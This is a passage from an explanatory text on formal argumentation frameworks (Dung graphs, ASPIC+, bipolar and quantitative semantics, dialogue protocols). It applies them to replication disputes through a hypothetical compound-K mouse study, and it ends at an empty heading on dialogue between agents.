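Lab B took its result as a rebuttal. K had no effect in its mice, so the lab concluded that K has no effect in mice generally. This is the boldest reading because it requires inferring a negative claim about all mice from one experiment.

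Lab B could instead have argued that Lab A's measurements must be wrong, which would undermine A3. But a null result in other mice is weak evidence of a measurement error. A3's premise also contradicts Lab B's claim, so the two attack each other, and most people would trust first-hand measurements over an inference from another lab's animals.

Checking the original data is a more direct way to undermine a finding. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports a project in which 67 teams tried to recompute the results of 64 articles in a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the final datasets, but only 28.4% from the raw data. The main difficulty was reconstructing how the original researchers had cleaned the data and built the final sample. Many of these failures therefore show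 poor record-keeping, which is a reason to ask for better records but not yet to think the numbers are false.

On a third reading, Lab A's measurements are correct but do not show that K made the difference. Perhaps the treated mice happened to have slower-growing tumours, and the difference disappeared when Lab B repeated the experiment. Lab B's result is then part of an argument that undercuts the step to A4, without committing Lab B to any view about K.

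Finally, the failure may limit the claim's scope. If Lab A used young mice and Lab B used old ones, K may work only in young mice. Lab B's result then undercuts only the inference from Lab A's mice to mice in general, and both labs' conclusions about their own mice can still be true.

The verdicts under the grounded rule, with no other arguments on record, are as follows.

| How the graph records Lab B's result | Verdict on Lab A's argument | What the community accepts about K |
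| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuttal, neither argument preferred | A4 and A5 undecided | Nothing |
| Rebuttal, Lab B's argument preferred | A4 and A5 rejected | It has no effect in mice |
| Undermines A3 and ranks above it | A3, A4 and A5 rejected | Nothing |
| Undercuts the step to A4 | A4 and A5 rejected | Nothing |
| Undercuts the step to A5 | A4 accepted, A5 rejected | It worked in Lab A's mice but not in Lab B's |

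All of these come from the same tumour measurements, but only one would justify a headline saying that K does not work. Each assumes that Lab B's mice received sound K, so if Lab C's analysis holds up, it reinstates Lab A's argument in every row.

Narrowing the claim is the most tempting option for Lab A because it concedes very little. If another laboratory then finds no effect in young mice, Lab A could narrow the claim again, to young females, and so on indefinitely. Each narrower claim needs evidence that the new condition, such as age, makes a difference, because saving the finding is not a reason to believe that it does.

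### What a successful replication adds

Suppose another laboratory repeats the experiment and finds that tumours grow more slowly in the treated mice. Its result can be a second argument for Lab A's claim. Because this argument has its own premises, it still supports the claim if the cage records later defeat *a*. The result can also answer a critical question. If a critic has argued that the difference Lab A found was due to chance, the new result rebuts that argument, which may reinstate *a*.

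In either role, the two positive results cannot override Lab B's result by outnumbering it, because Dung's rules do not involve counting arguments. Weighing repeated results requires the numerical methods described in the next section.

A second argument is valuable only if it does not share the first one's mistakes. Uygun-Tunc's *What is an informative replication?* describes a case of shared error. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and many French researchers confirmed it. They all detected the rays by judging the brightness of a dimly lit thread by eye, and suggestion could easily affect their judgement. During a later demonstration, the physicist Robert Wood secretly removed the prism that was supposed to be the source of the rays, and the observers went on reporting N-rays.

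ASPIC+ can represent Wood's objection. A rule for perception can have a slot for the observer, so a critic can undercut the inference from one witness's observation without undercutting the inference from anyone else's. Wood's test undercut the inference for every observer who used the same method. More confirmations of the same kind would have added arguments to the graph, but his objection would have defeated them all.

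### Whether a graph can settle where the blame lies

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with *auxiliary assumptions* about the instruments, the materials and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

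The compound K dispute shows what ASPIC+ makes of this. Take three ordinary premises: K slows tumour growth (H), the stock was sound (S), and the experiment was large enough to reveal the effect (N). To keep the example simple, let a strict rule say that, given all three, the treated mice will have slower tumours:

H, S, N → slower tumours

Lab B observed no difference. If nobody disputes the observation, the transpositions of the rule produce three arguments:

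- The stock was sound and the experiment was large enough, so K does not slow tumours.
- K slows tumours and the experiment was large enough, so the stock was not sound.
- K slows tumours and the stock was sound, so the experiment was too small.

Each argument's conclusion contradicts a premise of the other two, so all three attack one another. If the community trusts the three premises equally, the grounded set contains the observation but none of the three arguments. Each of the three preferred sets contains the argument against a different premise.

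Now suppose that the premise the community trusts least is that the stock was sound. The arguments against K and against the size of the experiment both rely on that premise, so they are weaker than the premises they attack, and their attacks fail. The argument against the stock succeeds, and the graph gives a definite result. But no one has examined the stock, so this result comes entirely from the community's ranking of the premises.

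So a graph records what someone has blamed, and we can use it to work out what else follows. This is still useful, because blaming the stock is a specific claim that a chemist can check. Unlike the ranking, Lab C's analysis gives a reason to doubt the stock that does not depend on anyone's prior opinion of it. The analysis also relies on auxiliary assumptions, and Lab B's sealed sample challenges one of them.

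### The experimenter's regress

Sometimes the disputed result is the usual test of whether an experiment worked. The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem in *Changing Order* (1985), drawing on the search for gravitational waves in the 1970s. Joseph Weber had reported signals that other physicists could not find. They needed to know the correct result to tell whether a detector was good, but they needed a good detector to learn whether the correct result was a signal or no signal. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*.

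Labs A and B could argue in the same circle. Lab A might argue that Lab B's staff must have mishandled the mice, because a competent team would have seen the effect, and Lab B might reply that a competent team would have seen nothing. An ASPIC+ argument has to start from premises, so neither lab can put this circle into the graph as it stands. Each has to enter its own competence as a premise, infer from its result whether K works, and then infer that the other lab made a mistake. The two arguments attack each other's premises, and the cautious rule accepts neither.

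Lab B could get around this problem with evidence of competence that does not depend on the disputed effect. For example, it could give some of its mice a drug that everyone agrees slows tumours. If it detected that drug's effect, its methods would be good enough to detect an effect of similar size from K. Physicists similarly tested their gravitational-wave detectors by feeding electrostatic pulses into them. Collins objected that this assumes gravitational waves would affect a detector in the same way as the pulses. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration, with other checks, gave the critics good reasons to reject Weber's results.

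Franklin's position seems stronger for ordinary laboratory science. Collins is right that calibration rests on an assumption, but people can argue about that assumption without first agreeing on whether the effect exists. They can argue about Lab C's chemistry in the same way, and Wood's removal of the prism tested the observers whether or not N-rays were real.

### Replications that test a particular assumption

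Uygun-Tunc proposes designing replications around checks of this kind. Duhem's problem has no purely logical solution, because nobody can state every auxiliary assumption. In practice, scientists expect only some assumptions to matter and cover the rest with an "other things being equal" clause, but something in that clause may matter too. On this account, a replication is informative to the extent that it tests an assumption that might explain the original result in another way.

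This changes the usual debate about whether replications should be close or conceptual. A *close* replication keeps the original methods and tests whether the result came from sampling error or from background conditions that the original researchers didn't describe. Uygun-Tunc distinguishes three explanations for a close replication that disagrees with the original: the replication may have missed a real effect, the original effect may depend on an unspecified condition, or the original finding may have been a false positive. Large replications of *ego depletion*, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, failed to find the effect but didn't settle which of these explanations was correct.

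A close replication cannot test the assumptions it shares with the original, as the N-ray researchers found. A *conceptual* replication changes the methods, often in several ways at once. If Lab B had changed the strain, the dose and the way of measuring tumours, any of these changes could have caused a null result. Uygun-Tunc argues that the replicators would learn nothing specific from a success either, unless they had chosen in advance which assumption to test.

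If a laboratory reproduces Lab A's result with other mice, fresh K and a scanner instead of callipers, faulty callipers at Lab A are no longer a good explanation of the effect. The success makes several objections less plausible at once, although it does not show which conditions the effect needs. A failure to reproduce the result after so many changes is much harder to interpret.

Lab B would do better to repeat the experiment with two treated groups, one given K from its old bottle and the other given fresh K. If only the fresh K slowed the tumours, this would be strong evidence that the old stock had caused the earlier failure. If neither did, Lab A could no longer blame the old stock. In graph terms, Lab B would be choosing an attack that might not succeed and collecting evidence about whether it does. Someone still has to judge which doubt is most pressing, and Uygun-Tunc thinks that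 current replication practice mostly lacks the analysis needed to make that judgement.

### How often findings replicate depends on the question

The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 study of psychology was one of several large projects that tried to measure how many published findings replicate. Across hundreds of attempts in these projects, about half of the replications with a good chance of detecting the effect found statistically significant evidence in the original direction. Effects were on average about half as large as in the original studies.

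The latest and broadest results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers took part. They replicated findings with new evidence, repeated original analyses on the same data, and tried different analyses of that data. If repeating an analysis didn't reproduce the reported numbers, that would undermine the numbers themselves, whereas a result that vanished under another reasonable analysis would undermine the inference from them.

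*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Teams used original materials where they could, and reviewers examined each plan in advance, including an original author if one agreed. The replications found a statistically significant result with the original pattern for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when each paper is counted once. The rate for papers ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, though the education figure is based on only 13 papers.

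Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve other criteria of success, and the success rates for papers ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The rates differ partly because some criteria could not be used for every paper, and partly because the criteria measure different things. The table gives five of the criteria.

| Criterion for success | Papers that passed | What a failure attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original and replication data together show a significant effect | 74.8% | The claim that there is good evidence of an effect |
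| The replication effect is not clearly smaller than one the original study could have detected | 69% | The inference from the original data |
| The replication alone shows a significant effect with the same pattern | 49.3% | Nothing, without a further argument |
| The replication's estimate lies within the original's margin of error | 39% | The reported size of the effect |
| The original estimate lies within the replication's margin of error | 28.6% | The reported size of the effect |

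The criterion in the second row, which statisticians call *small telescopes*, comes closest to a formal undercut. Failing it means that the original study was too small to provide evidence for an effect as weak as the one in the replication, though the effect may still exist. The combined test at the top of the table is generous because it includes the original data and the project selected only positive findings. The two criteria at the bottom are oddly strict because a replication can fail them by finding a larger effect than the original.

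The third row is the criterion people usually have in mind, and it had a correlation of 0.98 with researchers' own judgements of whether a finding had replicated. But a null result does not show that there is no effect. The replication result was null in 40.4% of the papers and significant in the opposite direction in only 9.7%, so about four fifths of the failures gave no direct evidence for a contrary claim.

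The replications were large enough that the median one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. A null result is therefore a good reason to doubt the original effect size, but a weaker reason to conclude that there was no effect, because the typical replication effect was much smaller. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was expected, since selecting significant findings favours studies that overestimated their effects.

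The replicators also had to decide what counted as testing the same claim. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that showed participants President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, sitting presidents or national leaders. If the new result differs, people who read the claim differently will disagree about whether the result attacks it.

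Two studies may not be enough for a verdict, even when the claim and criterion are agreed. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) tested the criteria in simulations based on the SCORE data and found that they could not reliably produce a verdict at typical sample sizes. A reanalysis that combined each original with its replication rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs, depending on the method. The combined estimates were much closer to the replications' effect sizes than to the originals'. For many of these findings, the most defensible entry in a graph would record an attack on the reported effect size and leave the existence of the effect undecided.

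## Support and the weight of repeated evidence

Suppose ten laboratories repeat Lab A's experiment with sound K, find no effect, and each conclude that K does not work in mice. Each of their arguments attacks *a*, and *a* attacks all ten. Most biologists would then seriously doubt Lab A's finding. But Dung's rules do not consider how many arguments are on each side, so the grounded rule leaves all eleven undecided, just as it left *a* and *b* undecided when only Lab B had reported.

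Researchers have extended Dung's graphs with support arrows and with numerical weights. The arrows alone do not solve this problem.

### Three meanings of a support arrow

A *bipolar argumentation framework* is a Dung graph with a second relation, support. Its users have to decide what a support arrow commits them to, and there are several answers:

- *Deductive support*: anyone who accepts the supporter must also accept what it supports.
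- *Necessary support*: nobody can accept the supported argument without also accepting the supporter.
- *Evidential support*: nobody can accept an argument unless a chain of support connects it to evidence.

These readings can give different results for the same graph. Let *k* be the claim that K slows tumour growth in mice, represented by its own node. Lab A's experiment *a* and a later positive experiment *g* both support *k*. Critics then raise objections that nobody answers.

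| Target of the objections | Deductive | Necessary | Evidential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* only | k stands | k falls | k stands |
| *a* and g | k stands | k falls | k falls |
| k itself | k, *a* and g fall | only k falls | only k falls |

Under necessary support, a claim can be accepted only if all its supporters are, which is appropriate for premises but not for replications. Under deductive support, k remains accepted even after both experiments have failed, because nothing attacks k directly. Deductive support also means that accepting *a* requires accepting k, so anyone who rejects k must reject *a* too, even if Lab A's measurements are correct.

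*Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* illustrates a similar problem with a dispute over who owns a violin. A newspaper reports that Clara says Anne-Sophie owns it, while Diego says Hilary does. A careful reader might accept that Clara said this and suspend judgement about the owner. Deductive support rules out that position, because anyone who accepts the report must also accept the argument, based on Clara's word, that Anne-Sophie owns the violin.

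For scientific claims, the evidential reading gives the most sensible answers in the table, but none of the three readings makes ten results count for more than one. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that a graph with deductive or necessary support can be translated into an equivalent graph with only attacks.

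*A characterization of types of support between structured arguments*, by Cohen, Parsons and colleagues, examines how ASPIC+ arguments can support one another. One person may favour a hike because the summer weather will be good, and another because hiking is good exercise. Each argument strengthens the case for the hike, but accepting one does not commit anyone to the other. Two independent experiments are related in the same way. Giving the claim its own node, as in the K example, helps because each experiment then supports the claim and not the other experiment. The paper finds only one proper match between the forms of support in ASPIC+ and those in abstract graphs.

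### Tracing support back to evidence

In *Evidential Reasoning in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Oren, Norman and Preece objected that some rules for bipolar graphs gave counterintuitive results when people reason from evidence. Oren and Norman, in *Semantics for Evidence-Based Argumentation*, then defined an *evidential argumentation system*, which has arguments, attacks, supports and a special argument η (eta) that represents the environment. An argument has evidential support if η supports it directly, or if arguments that all have evidential support themselves jointly support it.

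An attack counts only if the attackers have evidential support. To accept an argument, an agent needs evidential support for it and an answer to every such attack. The answer can defeat an attacker or break the chain of support that connects the attacker to the evidence, η.

In Oren and Norman's example, one witness says he saw a man fly by waving his arms, and another says the man waved his arms but did not fly. It was dark, so neither statement is reliable. With both statements defeated, nothing supports the conclusion that the man flew, so the system does not accept it. If the witnesses had disagreed about a bird, the system would accept that it flew, because background knowledge about birds supports that conclusion without either statement.

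For compound K, η would support Lab A's tumour measurements, which would in turn support the claim. An anonymous remark about a broken freezer could defeat Lab B's argument in ASPIC+, but here it would have no effect until someone connected it to evidence. The community would still have to decide what counts as evidence.

Later versions also let arguments attack or support an arrow. *Evidential-Based Higher-Order Set Argumentation Framework* (Tang, 2026) combines this with joint attacks and supports, in which several elements, including other arrows, act together. For example, Lab C's analysis of one bottle counts against another laboratory's result only if that laboratory used the same batch. In Tang's framework, a delivery record showing that it did can support the attack itself, and the attack no longer holds if the record turns out to be wrong.

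Tang gives two rules, which differ when arguments support each other in a circle. Suppose two papers each cite the other as their evidence. The strict rule rejects both because neither has evidence from outside the circle. The tolerant rule allows both to be true, both false or both undecided, since evidence may yet appear. Tang defends the tolerant rule with the theory of relativity, which Einstein and others upheld before experiments had confirmed it. However, general relativity had some evidence from the start, since it explained a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The tolerant rule may suit decisions about what to investigate, but a list of established findings needs the strict one.

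Oren and Norman acknowledge that in their system, no amount of support can cancel an attack once it succeeds. They suggest that giving arguments values might overcome this weakness.

### Base scores and final strengths

A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* consists of arguments, attacks, supports and a function τ that gives each argument x a *base score* τ(x) between 0 and 1. The base score is the argument's weight before accounting for its attackers and supporters. A rule then computes the argument's *final strength* ρ(x), where 0 means complete rejection and 1 means complete acceptance.

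One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, as a way to support decisions about complex problems. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, extended it to bipolar frameworks. The rule first compares the attackers with the supporters:

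π(x) = [product of (1 − ρ(y)) over all attackers y of x] − [product of (1 − ρ(z)) over all supporters z of x]

If x has no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding product is 1. The result then moves x up or down from its base score:

- If π(x) > 0, then ρ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) × π(x).
- If π(x) ≤ 0, then ρ(x) = τ(x) + τ(x) × π(x).

So if π(x) is 0.1, the argument moves a tenth of the way from its base score towards 1, and if π(x) is −0.1, it moves a tenth of the way towards 0.

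Suppose the claim that K slows tumour growth has a base score of 0.5. Lab A's experiment *a* supports it with a score of 0.8, and Lab B's experiment *b* attacks it with a score of 0.7. The experiments no longer attack each other, because each now bears directly on the claim. The products are 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for the attack and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for the support, so π is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

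Lab C then adds analysis d, which attacks b and has a score of 0.6. For b, π is (1 − 0.6) − 1 = −0.6, so its strength falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.28. For the claim, π is now 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52, so its strength rises to 0.76.

With *a* alone, the claim would have scored 0.9. Lab C's analysis therefore restores only part of what Lab B's experiment took away, whereas Dung's rules would have fully reinstated *a*. Rahwan and colleagues found a similar partial recovery in people's confidence.

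### Ten failed replications with numbers

The table uses the example of the ten laboratories again. The claim starts with a strength of 0.5, Lab A's experiment supports it with strength 0.8, and each failed replication attacks it with strength 0.7. *Quadratic energy* is a rival rule that adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. If the difference is α, the claim's strength moves a fraction α²/(1 + α²) of the way towards 1 when α is positive, or towards 0 when α is negative.

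| Failed replications | Grounded rule | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Undecided | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Undecided | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 10 | Undecided | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Both numerical rules respond to repetition, but DF-QuAD soon stops responding. However many laboratories fail, their product cannot fall below 0, so Lab A's single experiment keeps the claim from dropping below 0.40. Alfano and colleagues criticise a more extreme form of this behaviour, in which an argument with at least one attacker and one supporter of strength 1 keeps its base score, however many attackers and supporters it has.

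They also criticize adding up strengths. If a claim has a base score of 1 and every attacker and supporter has a strength of 1, quadratic energy gives the claim a strength of 0.2 whether it has two attackers and no supporters or 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters, although the second dispute is nearly even. They propose shrinking the difference between attack and support when it is small compared with the total of the two. With seven attackers and five supporters, one version of their rule gives the claim a strength of 0.9.

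The choice of rule can therefore matter as much as the evidence. In an example about AI and jobs, Alfano and colleagues used the same graph and base scores but computed final strengths of 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under another rule. A final strength of 0.76 for compound K means little to a reader who does not know which rule produced it, and it is not a 76% probability that K works.

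### Choosing the base scores

The base scores must come from outside the formulas. A community might set them according to an experiment's size, its use of random assignment or the laboratory's past reliability. Some recent systems use a language model to assign them. A natural starting point for an untested claim is 0.5.

The base scores can decide whether the claim ends above or below its starting point. If b had a score of 0.9 instead of 0.7 and Lab C had not reported, the claim would end at 0.45 instead of 0.55. A base score should leave out anything that the graph records separately. Lowering b's score because of the spoiled stock and also drawing Lab C's attack would penalise Lab B twice for the same fault.

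### Strengths in graphs with cycles

In a graph without cycles, a program can calculate the strengths in one pass by evaluating each argument after its attackers and supporters. Arguments in a cycle can't be ordered this way, so the program starts with the base scores and reapplies the formulas until the strengths stop changing.

When arguments attack each other, their strengths may never settle. Suppose *a* and *b* attack each other and there are no other arguments. With base scores of 0.8 and 0.7, their strengths under DF-QuAD settle at about 0.55 and 0.32. If both base scores are 1, both strengths drop to 0 in the first round. Because each argument's attacker now has a strength of 0, both return to 1 in the next round, and this repeats forever.

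Alfano and colleagues proved that a smoothed version of one of their rules always settles if the influence of attackers and supporters is small enough. The limit depends on the largest number of arrows into any one argument. At full influence, their rules settled in at least 95% of randomly scored test graphs with 100 to 3,000 arguments. But when the influence is reduced, even a large body of evidence cannot move a claim very far from its base score.

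### Counting the same mice twice

Suppose Lab A publishes a second paper about the same mice, and someone adds it to the graph as d, another supporter with strength 0.8. The supporters' product falls from 0.2 to 0.04, π rises to 0.68, and the claim's strength rises from 0.76 to 0.84. If the second paper only repeats the first one's measurements, it adds no evidence, but DF-QuAD treats it like a result from a new laboratory.

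In medicine, several reports of one trial can be mistaken for independent evidence. Testing Treatments' *Recognizing vested interests and spin in SRs* (2015), part of a guide to fair tests of treatments, describes "salami slicing", in which researchers spread one trial over several reports without making clear that the reports are not independent. The guide recommends registering every trial at the start under a unique identifier, which makes this confusion less likely. A graph could use the same identifiers to detect reports of the same trial.

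The extra paper still inflates the claim's strength after someone objects to how Lab A assigned its mice. If the objection has strength 0.6 and attacks both papers, each paper's strength falls to 0.32 and the claim ends at 0.63. With only the first paper, the claim would have ended at 0.52.

Bayesian reasoning handles the duplicate correctly. It compares how probable the evidence would be if K works (H) and if K does not work (H′). For two results E₁ and E₂,

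P(E₁, E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H),

and the same holds for H′. As Wüthrich and Steele (2017) explain in *The problem of evaluating automated large-scale evidence aggregators*, the separate probabilities P(E₁ | H) and P(E₂ | H) can be multiplied only if the results are independent given the hypothesis.

Suppose Lab A's result is four times as likely if K works as if it does not, and the odds on K were even beforehand. The result raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. An equally informative independent result raises them to 16 to 1, or 0.94. If the second paper instead repeats the first one's data, E₂ is certain once we know E₁, whether or not K works, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Some of the simulated scientists in a later section update their beliefs with Bayes' rule.

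Most real cases fall between these extremes. If Lab A measured the same tumours again with a scanner, the new paper would help rule out faulty callipers but not a bad assignment of mice to groups. A Bayesian then needs a value for P(E₂ | E₁, H), which few people could give confidently. Wüthrich and Steele observe that people often treat reports as independent whether or not they have doubts about this. When a graph's users cannot estimate the dependence, merging results from the same animals into one argument seems the safer default. This may undervalue the second paper, but it prevents a laboratory from strengthening its claim by dividing up its results.

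It also helps to measure how much a claim depends on one laboratory. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) defines ways to measure this for any set of arguments, such as all those from one agent. The simplest removes the whole set and records how much the claim's strength changes. Removing either of Lab A's papers alone lowers the claim's strength only from 0.84 to 0.76, so each seems to contribute 0.08. Removing both lowers it to 0.36, so together they contribute 0.48. The measure doesn't correct the double counting, but it shows that the claim depends heavily on Lab A.

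### Probabilities for whole graphs

*Probabilistic argumentation* keeps Dung's rules but treats the graph as uncertain. In one common version, each argument has a probability of being present. A program lists every possible graph, applies the chosen semantics to each, and adds up the probabilities of the graphs in which a given argument is accepted.

In the first graph of the K dispute, *a* and *b* attack each other and *d* attacks *b*. The grounded set contains *a* if *a* is present and either *b* is absent or *d* is present. If *a*, *b* and *d* are present independently with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the probability of this is 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.58. Without *d*, Lab C's analysis, it would be 0.24.

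The result has a clearer meaning than a final strength because it is the chance that *a* survives if the input probabilities are right. However, Alfano and colleagues note that calculating it exactly can be very hard in general. Three arguments give only eight possible graphs, but 30 give more than a billion. Quantitative bipolar frameworks usually need far less computing time.

Probabilities can also apply to the rules that arguments use. Rienstra does this in a probabilistic version of ASPIC, the forerunner of ASPIC+, where uncertainty about a rule carries over to the arguments built on it. This gives another way to avoid double counting. If both of Lab A's papers rely on the same rule, which has a probability of 0.8, and nothing else is in doubt, the chance that at least one of their arguments is active is 0.8. Treating the arguments as independent would give 0.96.

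### Combining clinical trials through arguments

Doctors choosing a treatment have to weigh different kinds of results as well as repeated ones. *Aggregating Evidence about the Positive and Negative Effects of Treatments* (Hunter and Williams, 2016) presents a method for doing this with attack graphs. Its simplest example compares the contraceptive pill with no treatment. A risk ratio below 1 means the outcome is less common with the pill.

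| Item | Outcome | Risk ratio | Favours | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e1 | Pregnancy | 0.05 | Pill | 0.01 |
| e2 | Ovarian cancer | 0.99 | Pill | 0.07 |
| e3 | Breast cancer | 1.04 | No treatment | 0.01 |
| e4 | Deep vein thrombosis | 1.02 | No treatment | 0.05 |

The method turns such a table into a verdict as follows:

1. Make an argument from every group of results that favour the same treatment. Here {e1}, {e2} and {e1, e2} favour the pill, and {e3}, {e4} and {e3, e4} favour no treatment.
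2. Let arguments for opposite conclusions attack each other.
3. Use the patient's or doctor's preferences to remove some of these attacks. For someone who values a large reduction in pregnancies above small reductions in cancer or thrombosis, the arguments containing e1 attack those against the pill but not the reverse.
4. Add *meta-arguments*, which attack arguments that rest on weak evidence. "Not statistically significant" attacks {e2} and {e1, e2}.
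5. Apply the grounded rule.

Nothing attacks {e1}, so the rule accepts it and rejects all three arguments against the pill. The argument {e1, e2} fails because it includes a weak result, but the stronger result, e1, still counts because the method also made an argument from e1 alone.

Other meta-arguments attack evidence that comes from flawed trials, covers narrow groups of patients or has inconsistent outcomes. In evidence on preventing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, the risk ratio was 0.26 for heparin and 0.83 for aspirin. Heparin appears far more effective, but its evidence came from trials that were neither randomised nor blinded and covered very narrow groups of patients. A meta-argument against such trials defeats the case for heparin, however large the reported benefit.

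Hunter and Williams tested the method on three guidelines, on glaucoma, high blood pressure and pre-eclampsia, from NICE, the British institute that advises on treatments. Together, the guidelines covered 56 items of evidence and 16 treatment options. The method's results were consistent with NICE's recommendations, although NICE's were sometimes more refined because its experts also drew on economic models and clinical experience. The test is limited because the evidence came from the guidelines themselves and the researchers chose the preferences, so agreement shows mainly that the method can reproduce expert reasoning from the same material.

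They also applied it to lung cancer, using more than 200 items of evidence on 27 combinations of chemotherapy and radiotherapy. They tried eight combinations of preferences and meta-arguments. They report that their analysis is finer-grained than the existing review by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence.

### Comparison with meta-analysis

A *meta-analysis* combines studies of one outcome by averaging their effects, usually giving more weight to larger studies. If Lab A found that K slowed tumour growth by 22%, and ten equally large experiments found no difference, the result would be an average slowing of 2%. This estimate is more useful than "undecided", and each new study can make it more precise.

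Meta-analysis can also find an effect that no single study establishes. Two independent trials of equal size and similar effect, each with a p-value of 0.07, give a combined p-value of about 0.01. Hunter and Williams's meta-argument about significance would exclude both trials if the trials were entered in the table separately. Wüthrich and Steele object to such all-or-nothing judgements, since a slightly weaker study should count for slightly less.

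The argument method's advantage is that it combines different outcomes. A patient cannot decide whether to take the pill from its average effects on pregnancy and thrombosis alone, because the decision also depends on how much each outcome matters to them. Cochrane's *An argument-based approach to aggregation of evidence involving multiple outcome indicators* (2016), a webinar by Hunter and Williams, introduced reviewers to this use of the method. The argument method and meta-analysis can also be used together, as with the three NICE guidelines, where every item of evidence was a meta-analysis.

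The method is weakest when studies of the same outcome conflict, as those of compound K do. According to Wüthrich and Steele, Hunter and Williams propose either running a meta-analysis first or relying on meta-arguments to eliminate one side. Wüthrich and Steele call the second option "a bit hopeful" and note that the method has no majority rule to fall back on.

Both techniques still require judgement about dependence. A meta-analysis that includes Lab A's mice twice overstates the certainty of its result, and averaging many N-ray reports would have produced a more precise but still wrong result. Wüthrich and Steele suggest judging an automated method by whether its users can vary doubtful choices, such as the threshold for significance or the extra weight given to randomised trials, and see whether the conclusion changes. They also argue against including every available study if this means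 treating each one so crudely that the conclusion becomes less accurate.

The K graph only partly passes this test. Merging Lab A's two papers lowers the claim's score from 0.84 to 0.76, which would change few people's minds. Also removing Lab C's analysis lowers it to 0.55, so re-examining the bottle would be more useful than a third paper about the same mice.

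## Rules for exchanging arguments between agents

The graphs in the previous sections contained every relevant argument. In practice, agents have to assemble a graph from knowledge that none of them has in full. Suppose Lab B has several bottles of K, and Lab C analysed bottle 12 and found that the K in it had degraded. Only Lab B knows which bottle it used for its mice, so neither laboratory alone can build the objection to Lab B's experiment.

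Agents can exchange arguments under a *dialogue protocol*, a set of rules that determines which moves each agent may make at each point. According to *An Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2009), agents may not want to pool everything they know instead, because some of the information may be private, as medical records are, and sending all of it may require too much communication.

### The parts of a protocol

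Most protocols use some of the following moves.

| Move | What the agent does | Effect on its public commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assert | States a claim | Adds the claim |
| Question | Asks whether a claim is true | None |
| Challenge | Asks for the reasons behind a claim | None |
| Argue | Gives premises for a claim | Adds the premises |
| Concede | Accepts another agent's claim | Adds the claim |
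| Retract | Withdraws a claim | Removes the claim |

Each agent's commitments go into a *commitment store*, a list that all participants can read and that may differ from what the agent privately believes. Parsons and McBurney point out in *Logics of Argumentation for Chance Discovery* that nobody can fully verify an agent's private beliefs, but others can check whether its public statements are consistent and ask for the reasons behind them. If Lab B has asserted that its stock was intact, it must retract that assertion before blaming the stock for a surprising result.

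A protocol also needs rules for taking turns, ending the dialogue and determining its outcome. Two agents usually alternate. The dialogue may end when both decline to add anything, and the outcome may be a winner or a verdict computed from the commitment stores.

An agent chooses among the legal moves according to its *strategy*. *Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence* describes how Prakken divides argumentation models into four layers. The upper two are protocol and strategy. The lower two, covered in earlier sections, determine what supports or contradicts what, and which arguments defeat which.

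### Persuasion, inquiry and information-seeking

Douglas Walton and his fellow argumentation theorist Erik Krabbe classify dialogues by what the participants know at the start, what each of them wants and what they want jointly. Three of their six main types are especially relevant to scientific claims:

- In an *information-seeking* dialogue, one participant asks another who probably knows the answer. Lab C might ask Lab B which bottle it used.
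- In an *inquiry*, no participant knows the answer, and they try to find it together. Labs B and C might try to establish whether Lab B's experiment shows anything about K.
- In a *persuasion* dialogue, one participant tries to make another adopt a view. Lab A might try to convince Lab B that K works.

The other three types are negotiation, deliberation about what to do, and quarrelling. One dialogue can contain another. Parsons and McBurney give the example of software agents that each monitor part of a river. An agent that expects a flood may have to persuade an agent downstream to release water from a dam, and the two may first need to ask other agents about water levels. *An Implemented Dialogue System for Inquiry and Persuasion* (Riley, Atkinson and colleagues, 2012) describes a working system in which agents hold inquiries while deciding how to act.

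Persuasion and inquiry dialogues can use almost the same moves. Black and Hunter note that Prakken's persuasion dialogues look very similar to their own inquiry dialogues but differ in strategy. An agent trying to persuade may withhold facts that would hurt its case, whereas an agent conducting an inquiry contributes everything that might affect the outcome. The next section discusses the problem of withheld facts.

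### How two agents build one argument tree

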